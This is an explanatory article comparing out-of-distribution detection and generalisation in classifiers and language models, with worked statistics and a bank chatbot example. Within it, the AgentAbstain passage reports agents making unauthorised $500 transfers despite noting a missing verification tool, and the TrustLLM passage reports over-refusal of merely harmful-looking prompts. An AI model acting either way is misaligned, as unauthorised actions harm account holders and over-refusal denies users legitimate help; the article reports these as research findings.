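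A further test supports the idea that the conflict comes from a shared signal. Zhang and colleagues added DUL's penalty on changes in label probabilities to the two older methods. Outlier exposure recovered its accuracy, from 72.57% to 87.41%, but its FPR95 worsened from 6.63% to 29.56%. Its detector uses only the label probabilities, so limiting changes in them removed most of the signal it relies on. Energy training also recovered its accuracy, reaching 87.45%, and its FPR95 rose only to 6.17%. The energy score can change while the label probabilities stay the same, so it could still be used for detection under the penalty.

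SCONE did less well in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, with 78.80% accuracy on noisy images, probably because the outliers in that comparison contained no noisy versions of the familiar classes. In Bai and colleagues' own tests, SCONE had almost no advantage over WOODS when they left such images out of the wild data.

### The missing experiment on text

All these training experiments use images, and a direct repetition with a language model is hard to find. In studies of fine-tuned RoBERTa, detection got worse as ID accuracy improved, but the model was not trained on outliers. Abbas and colleagues trained Llama 2 on synthetic outliers and checked its accuracy on ordinary comments. That check may not reveal a loss of generalisation, because in the image experiments accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed while accuracy on shifted data fell.

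There are reasons to expect a similar trade-off in text. A language model fine-tuned to choose among fixed labels also produces label probabilities, and outlier exposure would flatten them in the same way. But a model trained on much of the web may represent Scots and balance questions so differently that lowering its confidence on one barely affects the other. For chatbots that write free text, over-refusal may be a related problem, but the theorem does not cover it.

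The bank could run the experiment itself by fine-tuning two copies of its classifier on the same transfer messages and giving one copy balance questions and other off-topic requests as outliers. It would then measure each copy's accuracy on transfer requests in Scots, and its FPR95 on kinds of request that appear in neither training file. If the copy trained on outliers had a lower FPR95 but was less accurate on the Scots requests, the bank would have found the same conflict in text.

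## How far one score predicts the other across models

The image experiments showed that training a classifier to detect outliers can make it generalise worse. But a bank choosing between finished models, knowing only how well each one detects unfamiliar requests, might still be able to assume that the best detector will also cope best with Scots. Suppose outlier training lowers every model's accuracy on Scots by 10 points, but large models start 20 points ahead of small ones and are also better detectors. Large models would then lead on both tests, and a good score on one would help predict a good score on the other.

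### TrustLLM's two tests

In *TrustLLM*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 16 language models on both out-of-distribution detection and generalisation. The models are from 2023, so the scores are dated, but few studies report both for so many language models.

To test detection, the researchers used requests that a language model could not fulfil on its own. They drew 520 from ToolE, a collection of requests that call for outside tools, and two people removed any that a model could answer. They added 40 general requests, such as "What time is it now?" The score is the share of requests that a model refused. Many current chatbots can search the web or produce audio, so refusing some of these requests would now be a mistake.

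The generalisation test used 400 product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and 100 synthetic patient records from DDXPlus. The model had to label each review as positive, neutral or negative, and choose among 50 diagnoses for each patient. Both datasets were counted as OOD because they appeared after 2021 and so were probably missing from most of the models' training data. The overall F1 is the average of the F1 scores on the two datasets.

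| Model | Refusal rate | Rank | Overall F1 | Rank | DDXPlus F1 | Flipkart F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.5% | 1 | 0.923 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.952 |
| ChatGPT | 69.7% | 2 | 0.867 | 6 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| Vicuna-33b | 68.5% | 3 | 0.785 | 11 | 0.649 | 0.920 |
| WizardLM-13b | 64.3% | 4 | 0.871 | 5 | 0.795 | 0.947 |
| Vicuna-13b | 63.5% | 5 | 0.839 | 7 | 0.773 | 0.904 |
| ChatGLM2 | 62.7% | 6 | 0.778 | 12 | 0.611 | 0.945 |
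| Koala-13b | 55.2% | 7 | 0.584 | 15 | 0.305 | 0.864 |
| ERNIE | 54.8% | 8 | 0.795 | 10 | 0.649 | 0.942 |
| Vicuna-7b | 49.0% | 9 | 0.753 | 14 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| Llama2-7b | 46.5% | 10 | 0.777 | 13 | 0.592 | 0.962 |
| Llama2-70b | 46.1% | 11 | 0.873 | 4 | 0.781 | 0.965 |
| Llama2-13b | 43.2% | 12 | 0.884 | 2 | 0.802 | 0.966 |
| Mistral-7b | 40.7% | 13 | 0.822 | 8.5 | 0.765 | 0.878 |
| Oasst-12b | 39.8% | 14 | 0.883 | 3 | 0.810 | 0.957 |
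| PaLM 2 | 10.4% | 15 | 0.822 | 8.5 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| Baichuan-13b | 0.4% | 16 | 0.539 | 16 | 0.676 | 0.403 |

The correlations that follow are new calculations from these scores and do not appear in *TrustLLM*. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if a model's place in one gives little indication of its place in the other. With n models and a difference d between each model's two ranks, and no more than a few ties,

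ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Oasst-12b, for example, ranks 14th for refusals and 3rd for F1, so its d is 11 and it adds 121 to the sum of squared rank differences. Over all 16 models the sum is 555.5, which gives ρ = 0.18. In 68 of the 120 possible pairs of models, the model that refused more also had the higher F1, compared with about 60 expected by chance.

Even this weak agreement depends on two of the 16 models. GPT-4 ranks first on both tests and Baichuan-13b ranks last on both. Removing either one lowers ρ to 0.01, and removing both lowers it to −0.22. Both models belong in the calculation, but a correlation that changes sign without them is too fragile to rely on.

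A buyer who chose between Koala-13b and PaLM 2 on refusals alone would pick Koala-13b, which did much worse on the shifted data. Koala-13b refused over half of the impossible requests, more than any version of Llama 2, but its overall F1 was only 0.584, mainly because it got most of the diagnoses wrong. PaLM 2 refused about a tenth of the impossible requests and had an F1 of 0.822.

### What a correlation of 0.18 can show

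The low correlations between detection and generalisation are not enough to prove that they are separate abilities, because the two tests of generalisation in the same table also have a correlation of only 0.31 with each other. ChatGPT came second on diagnoses and 12th on reviews, while Llama2-7b came 15th and third. Detection, measured by refusal rate, has a correlation of 0.17 with the diagnoses and 0.00 with the reviews. If a low correlation were enough, diagnosing patients and labelling reviews would be nearly as separate from each other as either is from detection. They may be, since Boglioni and colleagues also found that one generalisation result can be a poor guide to another, but in that case there is no single generalisation ability for detection to predict.

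This disagreement also limits how high the main correlation could have been. A standard formula from psychological testing, 2r / (1 + r), estimates the reliability of the average of two tests from their correlation r, and here it gives 0.47. Even a perfect measure of the same underlying ability would then have an expected correlation with the average of √0.47, or about 0.69. The observed correlation of 0.18 is well below that, though the reliability estimate is rough.

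With only 16 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.35 to 0.62, so the true correlation could be mildly negative or fairly strongly positive. The interval should probably be wider still, because the models are not all independent of each other. Three are different sizes of Llama 2, and three are different sizes of Vicuna.

Some of the scores are also too close to rank. Nine models had an F1 between 0.935 and 0.966 on the reviews, and with 400 reviews, chance can easily shift a score near the top by 0.02. The prompt included the customer's star rating, which must have revealed many of the answers. On the diagnoses, a model that scored 0.77 on 100 records could plausibly have scored 0.69 or 0.85 on another 100.

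The refusal test has a different weakness: it contains no requests that the models should have answered. In another part of *TrustLLM*, Llama2-7b refused 57% of prompts that only looked harmful. It is unclear how many of its refusals in the detection test came from the same general caution.

### Ten classifiers of film reviews

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, although with much weaker models. They trained classifiers on short film reviews from SST-2 and ran both tests on them. For generalisation, they measured accuracy on long film reviews from IMDB. For detection, they used MSP, a score based on the probability of the top label, to pick out texts from five unrelated datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions.

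The table shows the ten models with results on both tests. The first seven had no language-model pre-training. One just counts words, and the other six average ready-made word embeddings (word2vec or GloVe) or pass them through a small network. FPR95 here is the share of SST-2 reviews that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD texts.

| Model | Accuracy on IMDB | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
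|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 73.9% | 0.542 | 88.4% |
| Average, GloVe | 74.5% | 0.645 | 76.9% |
| Average, word2vec | 76.4% | 0.518 | 86.2% |
| LSTM, word2vec | 78.0% | 0.493 | 92.2% |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 81.0% | 0.695 | 66.9% |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 81.0% | 0.725 | 63.1% |
| LSTM, GloVe | 82.1% | 0.604 | 85.4% |
| BERT Base | 87.5% | 0.881 | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 88.3% | 0.884 | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 92.8% | 0.887 | 43.0% |

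The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, also newly calculated here, is 0.79. In 36 of the 45 pairs of models, the model that generalised better was also better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This is much stronger evidence of a link than anything in *TrustLLM*.

Most of the correlation, however, comes from the gap between the pre-trained models and the rest. Among the seven older models the correlation is 0.38, and accuracy and AUROC rank the two models the same way in only 12 of 21 pairs. The LSTM with word2vec labelled 78% of the IMDB reviews correctly but did no better than chance at detection. The word-counting model was more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews, with an AUROC of 0.17 on the newsgroup dataset.

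Among the pre-trained models, whether the one that generalised best was also best at detection depends on the detection metric. RoBERTa generalised best, by 4.5 points, and its AUROC was slightly higher than the others'. But its FPR95 was worse than that of either version of BERT, largely because of the image captions. At the threshold that caught 95% of the captions, RoBERTa also flagged 61% of ordinary reviews, compared with 23% for BERT Large.

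Pre-training therefore seems to have improved both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the variety of the pre-training text may be one reason. The quantity of text cannot be the whole explanation, since GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. A shared cause like this makes one score a useful predictor of the other when a buyer compares very different models, but less useful when the models have had similar pre-training, as those on any current shortlist would have.

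### Good classifiers and unknown classes

The best evidence for a close link comes from images. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that recognise known classes and spot images from classes absent from their training. On small standard datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknown ones. That figure pools several datasets, so some of the correlation probably arises because handwritten digits are easier on both measures than small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

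A larger test avoids this problem. The researchers tested classifiers of many designs, all trained to recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The correlation between the two scores was 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 on both sets. One model, a vision transformer, did not follow the trend, but its pre-training had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

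Vaze and colleagues also showed that improving a classifier can improve detection. On TinyImageNet, the published AUROC for MSP was 0.577. They raised it to 0.827, still using MSP, through longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and other standard techniques. Their explanation is that more accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, so low confidence becomes a better sign of an unknown class. This assumes that the benefit of calibration extends to unknown classes, but a model can be well calibrated on known classes and still be highly confident about unknown ones.

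In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) suspected that earlier studies had mixed up the effects of training with those of a network's size and design. They therefore compared 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways, and ran 21 detectors on each version using eight OOD datasets.

Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard version, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, a decline so slight that it is safer to say detection stopped improving. Over the whole range the correlation was 0.04. The initial rise may be less general than it looks, since most of the low-accuracy versions had been trained to resist adversarial attacks.

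Higher accuracy helped MSP a good deal at first but made less difference to distance-based methods. Above the standard accuracy, some of the strongest detectors got clearly worse, while others hardly changed. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either one alone. A bank that compares two models with a single detector may therefore mostly learn which model suits that detector.

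Krumpl and colleagues also measured something that helps to explain why MSP so often appears to improve with accuracy. They split the ID images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. MSP separated the correct ones from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.907, but the wrong ones with only 0.677. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two:

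AUROC = 0.907a + 0.677(1 − a).

Increasing accuracy from 60% to 80% raises MSP's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.861, even if the classifier becomes no better at recognising OOD images. This happens because the classifier misclassifies fewer ID images, which were the ones MSP confused with OOD images. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.897 for both correctly classified and misclassified ID images, so this change would not improve its score. Having fewer misclassified images explains only part of the relationship between accuracy and AUROC, because AUROC also rose and then levelled off within each group.

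The two studies' findings can be reconciled because they compared different things. Vaze and colleagues compared ResNets of different sizes and found that larger ones did better at both tasks. Krumpl and colleagues held size and design fixed and found that techniques for improving accuracy did not reliably help detection and sometimes harmed it.

### From ordinary accuracy to generalisation

Both image studies measured accuracy on ID data, so they bear on generalisation only indirectly, through the link between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between the two across many image classifiers and natural shifts, but a weaker one for some kinds of artificial image corruption and for the Camelyon17 tissue images.

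Two correlations do not fix a third, but they do limit it. If ID accuracy has a correlation of a with detection and b with generalisation, the correlation between detection and generalisation in the same models must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose b, the correlation between ID accuracy and generalisation, is 0.9. If ID accuracy also has a correlation of 0.88 with detection, as Vaze and colleagues found for the harder unknown classes, then detection and generalisation must have a correlation of at least 0.58. If it has a correlation of only 0.04 with detection, as Krumpl and colleagues found, then the correlation between detection and generalisation could be anything from −0.40 to 0.47. The second result therefore shows that ID accuracy is a poor guide to detection among these 56 models, but it is much weaker evidence of how their detection relates to generalisation.

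### Evidence from newer language models

It is hard to find a study that runs both OOD tests on a large group of language models from 2025 or 2026. The closest comparisons test abstention instead of detection, and performance on ordinary tasks or under mild distribution shifts instead of OOD generalisation.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Claude did better than a simple classifier based on word frequencies at both detection and generalisation. The classifier caught 36.4% of out-of-scope requests, far fewer than Claude. On speech transcripts in which 29% of the words were wrong, Claude scored 92.5 and the classifier 80.0. But comparing Claude with such a simple classifier does little to help a bank choose between Claude and Gemini.

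The link between the two scores seems weaker among strong models. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly were better at abstaining on mathematics problems with missing facts, but worse at abstaining on questions whose answers had changed since training. In AA-Omniscience, the model with the most correct answers was far from the best at declining questions it could not answer.

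The most thorough recent test concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other, such as a missing detail or a failing tool, means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, when a verification tool was missing, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted the problem but still made unauthorised transfers of $500.

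Seventeen models averaged 80.6% correct on the first version of a task and 59.1% on the second. They got both versions right in only 45.7% of pairs. If the two results were independent, they would get both right in about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), so success on one version did not make success on the other more likely. The correlation between the two averaged −0.10 within models and was −0.25 across all combinations of model and problem type.

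These negative figures may reflect differences in how readily models act, rather than skill at one task damaging the other. A model that is quick to act will do well when it should act and badly when it should not, whatever its ability to tell the two apart. Gemini 3 Flash got 91.7% right when it should act and 43.6% when it should not, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.5% and 79.0%. Some of this difference is probably due to caution, which different instructions might change. The −0.25 also combines eight types of problem, and some, such as requests with conflicting conditions, are easy in the version that can be done and hard to recognise in the version that cannot.

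In *AgentAbstain*, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining between generations, whereas GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. These results are the best available indication that progress on either detection or generalisation need not bring progress on the other, although neither half of *AgentAbstain* is strictly an OOD test. A missing detail does not make a request unfamiliar, and the ordinary tasks do not depart from any stated reference distribution.

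### Unreliable or unrelated

The evidence suggests that one score does not reliably predict the other, but it does not show that the two are unrelated. That would require a precise estimate close to zero. The estimate from *TrustLLM* is too imprecise, and the film-review classifiers suggest that the scores are related.

The size of a correlation also depends on how varied the models are. Among people of all ages, height predicts reading ability well because adults are taller and read better than small children, but it doesn't help to predict which of two adults reads better. Similarly, a detection score can help to separate RoBERTa from a word counter but fail to separate two current frontier models. A bank usually shortlists models of similar general ability, so a correlation measured across a wide range of models will overstate how well one score predicts the other within its shortlist.

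### Designing a fair comparison

A better experiment would fine-tune every model on the same transfer messages and give each one both tests. The bank could write its test messages in four groups:

| | Known request (a transfer) | Unknown request (a balance question) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | ID accuracy | Should flag |
| Scots | Generalisation: should label correctly | Should flag |

Generalisation is accuracy on the Scots transfer requests. Detection is the AUROC for telling balance questions from transfer requests, calculated separately in each dialect. A detector that only reacts to Scots gains nothing on the Scots messages, because both kinds of request are in Scots. Mixing the dialects could raise the score of a detector that flags customers the bank wants to serve.

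For models that only give written replies, the tester can use the scoring rule from *AgentAbstain* and count a pair of requests as correct only if the model answers the known one and declines the unknown one. A model that always answers or always declines gets 0%, and one that declines at random with probability p gets p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The instructions must be the same for known and unknown requests, since *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that offering an extra "Unknown" option can lead models to abstain on problems they can solve.

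The tester needs several dialects and several unknown requests to measure how well the generalisation tests agree with one another and how well the detection tests agree with one another. Without those two figures, nobody can judge whether a correlation between detection and generalisation is low. The tester also needs several detectors, including at least one that does not rely on label probabilities, because Tajwar and colleagues and Krumpl and colleagues both found that the best detector changes with the data or the model.

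Testing enough models is the hardest requirement to meet. For a correlation near zero across n models, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96/√(n − 3). This gives ±0.54 with 16 models, and reducing it to ±0.2 takes about 100. Ten sizes and versions of the same model provide less evidence than ten models from different developers. The tester should choose the models before seeing any results and report how the correlation changes when each model is left out in turn.

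Finally, the tester should calculate the correlation twice, once as it stands and once after allowing for ID accuracy. If D is detection, G is generalisation and A is ID accuracy, the partial correlation is

(r_DG − r_DA r_GA) / √((1 − r_DA²)(1 − r_GA²)).

Suppose that detection and generalisation have a correlation of 0.6, and that their correlations with in-distribution (ID) accuracy are 0.7 and 0.8. Controlling for ID accuracy reduces the correlation between them to 0.09, so almost all of the apparent link comes from some models being better at the task in general. The 0.6 would still be useful to a bank that had only detection scores for a varied set of models. But a bank usually knows each model's accuracy on its own transfer messages, and the detection score would then add almost nothing to its prediction of how well the model handles Scots.

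## Using both results to decide when a system should answer

A bank that has measured both abilities still has to decide what its system should do with an unfamiliar message. Suppose the system receives 1,000 queries, of which 800 are ID and 200 are OOD. It answers 95% of the ID queries correctly, so it makes 40 errors on them. The bank then adds a perfect OOD detector, which blocks all 200 OOD queries and nothing else. The benefit depends on how well the model would have answered those 200:

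| Accuracy on OOD queries | Errors without the detector | Errors it prevents | Correct answers it discards | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 |

The detector has an AUROC of 1 in both rows. In the first row it discards four correct answers for every error it prevents, but in the second it discards only one for every four errors it prevents. The 40 errors on ID queries remain in both cases.

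Whether four lost answers are worth one prevented error depends on what each costs. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer, h the cost of passing a query to a clerk, and a the accuracy on OOD queries. Answering an OOD query costs (1 − a)w on average, so blocking is cheaper when

(1 − a)w > h.

If a wrong answer costs the bank £5 and having a clerk answer costs £2, the break-even accuracy is 60%. The bank should let the model answer OOD queries in the first row and block them in the second. If a wrong answer costs £50, it should block them in both rows. The rule assumes the clerk always answers correctly.

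Real detectors also miss some OOD queries and flag some ID ones. Suppose a detector flags 70% of the OOD queries and 5% of the ID queries, and OOD accuracy is 20%. If the flags are random within each group, the detector prevents 114 errors and discards 66 correct answers. But flags are rarely random. With an OOD accuracy of 80%, a detector that flags 100 of the 200 OOD queries might catch all 40 errors or none, and the detection rate and accuracy would be the same either way. The bank therefore has to record both the score and whether the model's answer was right for each test message.

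### Selective prediction

A system that answers some inputs and declines the rest is doing selective prediction. Chow analysed the idea for character recognition in 1957. The system answers x if its score s(x) is no higher than the threshold γ. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(γ) = P(s(x) ≤ γ),

risk(γ) = P(f(x) ≠ y | s(x) ≤ γ).

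In an invented example, the bank sorts ten test messages from the lowest score to the highest and finds that the model got the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong. Raising the threshold gives these results:

| Messages answered | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. A bank that can tolerate a risk of 15% would set the threshold to answer seven messages in ten, though it would want far more than ten test messages before relying on that figure. A better score ranks the errors later, which lowers the curve. The best possible score would rank all three errors last, keeping the risk at zero up to 70% coverage.

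The curve also shows the gap between a perfect OOD detector and a perfect error detector. When OOD accuracy is 80%, the model can answer 920 of the 1,000 queries correctly, so a perfect error detector would allow 92% coverage with no risk. The perfect OOD detector allows 80% coverage with a risk of 5%. These figures hold only when one query in five is OOD, so a tester should draw the curve on a mixture close to the traffic the system will receive.

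### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers conclude that detectors have been aiming at the wrong target. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs it labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct label. A detector should then flag whatever lies outside the scope, whether or not it resembles the training data. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. By this standard, the perfect OOD detector in the first row of the 1,000-query example catches only half of the errors (40 of 80), and only a fifth of its flags are errors. In the second row both figures are 80%.

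Guérin and colleagues ran the same check on real image classifiers. They paired each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets: three of unknown classes, three of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three of adversarial attacks. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image. Even with unknown classes, where every OOD answer is wrong by definition, the detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median test. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors, and many of the answers it discarded were correct.

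The 93% depends partly on the test's mix of ID and OOD images. If a test has equal numbers of ID images and images from unknown classes, and the classifier gets a share e of the ID images wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 1/(1 + e) of all errors. An ID error rate of 7.5% would give 93%. The figure is far lower when OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 messages are OOD and the model gets all of them wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,900, a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of the 595 errors, or about 17%.

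With the error-based target, testers also don't have to decide where OOD begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step marks an obvious boundary, but testers can check whether the classifier labelled each photograph correctly. The choice of target can also change which detector looks best. Of the six methods they compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors, but it did not stand out at detecting OOD images.

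Averly and Chao make nearly the same proposal in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* and use it to decide when a detector should reject covariate-shifted inputs. The detector should accept the shifted images that its particular classifier labels correctly and reject the others. That would mean rejecting them all if the classifier got every one wrong, or accepting them all if it got every one right, but real classifiers get some right and some wrong. In the bank example, a strong classifier should answer the Glasgow customer, while a weak one should pass the message to a clerk.

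In tests on classifiers trained on ImageNet, no existing detector was best at catching all three kinds of failure: unknown classes, misclassified shifted images and misclassified in-distribution images. MSP, the oldest of the scores, often beat newer ones at catching both kinds of misclassified image. That fits the earlier result on text, where MSP barely detected a switch to Yelp reviews, which the classifier handled well.

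Averly and Chao also found that the more accurate a classifier was on shifted images, the easier it was to detect the shifted images it got wrong. So on this definition, generalisation and detection tend to improve together, at least for images.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Ω(x) is unknown when the system is running. If the bank already knew the correct label for each message, it would not need the classifier. A deployed detector can only use the input and the model to compute a score that serves as a proxy for Ω(x).

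This reply does not refute the proposal, because Guérin and colleagues present it as a way to grade detectors. They build their detectors from the training data as usual, and note that testers can easily count errors because the test datasets have labels. They do suggest one change to how detectors are built, which is to leave out training examples that the classifier gets wrong. For Outside-the-Box, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

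The reply is stronger when applied to choosing a threshold. For the detectors that needed one, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1, which a tester can find only with the test labels. They left open how an operator should choose. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) addresses that question with the same error-based target. An operator who sets the threshold using past errors assumes that future errors will have similar scores, which may not hold for a new kind of input.

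Labels for correctness also take more work to produce than labels for origin. The bank knows that a message came from the Scots file without reading it, but someone has to read the message to judge the answer. A model's scope also changes whenever its developers retrain it, so the bank has to grade the detector again each time.

Aviation researchers have looked for proxies that track correctness more closely than unfamiliarity does. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based landing systems for aircraft, treats OOD detection as at best a rough guide to a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes first identifying the internal features on which the model's output depends. If those features are missing when the model processes a new image, a monitor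 discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This check doesn't require the correct answer at run time, but a model can presumably have all the right features active and still be wrong.

The bank can also check a small sample of messages later to find the correct answers. If clerks check 200 randomly chosen messages that the system answered and find 10 mistakes, the risk is about 5%, give or take 3 points. They should also check a sample of the blocked messages, comparing the answer the model would have given with the correct one. Without that second sample, the bank cannot tell whether it is closer to the first or second row of the opening table.

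### Predicting the quality of summaries and translations

For open-ended text, correctness is a matter of degree. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether an OOD score can predict output quality. Their goal, which they call selective generation, is for the system to show its output when the predicted quality is high and abstain otherwise. Their summariser was PEGASUS fine-tuned on BBC articles, which *AP-OOD* later used too.

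Their main OOD score compares two Mahalanobis distances:

s(x) = MD_ID(x) − MD_background(x).

The score is the distance from the embeddings of the training data minus the distance from the embeddings of a broad collection of web text. A strange BBC article may be far from both, and the subtraction then cancels much of that distance. One version of the score uses the embedding of the input, and another uses the embedding of the output.

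The output version worked very well as a detector, separating CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity scored 0.424, which is worse than guessing.

To measure quality, the researchers paid people to rate summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts and casual dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.3 means the rankings put 65% of pairs in the same order.

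| Score | τ with ratings, BBC articles only | τ with ratings, all four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| OOD score, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| OOD score, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output OOD score, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both OOD scores, weighted | 0.235 | 0.422 |

Among BBC articles, the OOD score barely predicts summary quality. It becomes the best single predictor only when the sources are mixed, probably because it distinguishes between sources and the summariser does worse on some than on others. Perplexity is informative among BBC articles but loses most of its predictive value on unfamiliar text, where its τ was 0.068 for the dialogues alone. The two scores therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses, and adding an article's percentile ranks on the two works better than using either score alone.

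The weighted combination does slightly better still, but Ren and colleagues fitted its weights on a tenth of the data, using an automatic measure of quality. A bank may have no such data for inputs it did not expect. Adding ranks needs no quality labels and performs almost as well. Even the best result is modest, since a τ of 0.422 means the two rankings agree on about 71% of pairs if there are no ties.

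On English-to-French translation, perplexity was the best single predictor of quality, as measured by an automatic metric. With all sources mixed, its τ was 0.286, against 0.195 for the input OOD score and 0.170 for the output OOD score. Summing the ranks of perplexity and the input OOD score raised τ to 0.361. The test set of legal texts shows why detection and quality need separate tests. None of the detectors could reliably tell these texts from the training data, with AUROCs of about 0.5 or lower, but the model translated them well, so the failure to detect them did no harm.

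Ren and colleagues then plotted average quality against the abstention rate. This is a risk–coverage curve with abstention rate (1 minus coverage) in place of coverage and quality in place of error. The combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate on both tasks. On summaries, the combined scores removed Reddit posts and dialogues first, and hardly any BBC, CNN or Daily Mail articles until the abstention rate reached about 30%. A pure OOD detector with a strict threshold would have blocked most of the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the start.

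These are small models by 2026 standards, each built for one task. *AP-OOD* has since improved detection on much the same data, but measured only how well the scores separate the sources. The paper distinguishes this from predicting which prompts a model will answer untruthfully, and leaves large language models mostly to future work. It is unknown whether its better detector would also choose better summaries.

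### What the simple and hard items in OODBench measure

*OODBench*, the benchmark for models that handle images and text, asks whether an image contains a certain kind of object. The researchers sorted the pairs of image and object into ID, simple OOD and hard OOD, and accuracy fell in that order for all ten models they tested. The drop from ID to hard OOD items was 20 to 30 points for most models and 26 points for GPT-4o. This result might seem to show that OOD scores predict errors in much newer systems.

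The sorting used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a caption matches an image. Each model flagged a pair if the object's true category scored below a threshold or lower than another category. Pairs flagged by only one model became simple items, and pairs flagged by both became hard items. People then checked a sample.

This procedure uses the true category, which a deployed system does not have. Flagging a pair because a wrong category scored higher is also close to flagging it because CLIP or BLIP-2 got the image wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that images that are hard for these two older models are also hard for newer ones. That is useful for building a difficult benchmark, but it is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the errors. For commercial models, whose training data are secret, the researchers count the drop in accuracy as part of the evidence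 that the items are OOD, so the same drop cannot also show that OOD status predicts errors.

The results also describe groups, and a large difference between groups does not guarantee good predictions for single inputs. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 ID items right, 80 of 100 simple ones and 65 of 100 hard ones. Using the group as a score to pick out the errors gives an AUROC of only 0.66, because the model still answers most of the hard items correctly. To show that a score predicts errors input by input, the researchers would have to compute it without using the true category and then draw a risk–coverage curve.

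### Filters that learn only what is safe

Safety filters make the same decision with higher stakes, blocking prompts that look harmful before they reach the chatbot. Most filters learn from labelled examples of harm, so new kinds of attack can get past them. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as OOD detection instead. Its filter, T3, learns from safe prompts alone and flags anything that differs too much from them.

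T3 uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public sets of instructions for chatbots. Three embedding models each turn every prompt into a list of numbers. A prompt's neighbourhood is a ball around it just large enough to hold its k nearest neighbours. For each embedding model, T3 computes four statistics about a new prompt. The first two are whether the new prompt falls within any safe prompt's neighbourhood and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. The other two are based on the safe prompts inside the new prompt's own neighbourhood. This gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 fits a statistical model to these numbers for the safe prompts and flags new prompts that are improbable under that model.

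Under the paper's definition, the size of the new prompt's own neighbourhood depends on the other prompts in the test, so a prompt's score could change with the batch it arrives in. This matters to a bank that receives messages one at a time.

The headline result comes from OffensEval, a set of offensive tweets. T3 had an FPR95 of 2.0%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts when it caught 95% of the harmful ones. DuoGuard, a trained filter that the paper calls the best baseline, had an FPR95 of 75.2%. Three other filters in the same table did better than DuoGuard, including Perspective API at 51.7% and PolyGuard at 53.2%, but their rates were still far higher than T3's.

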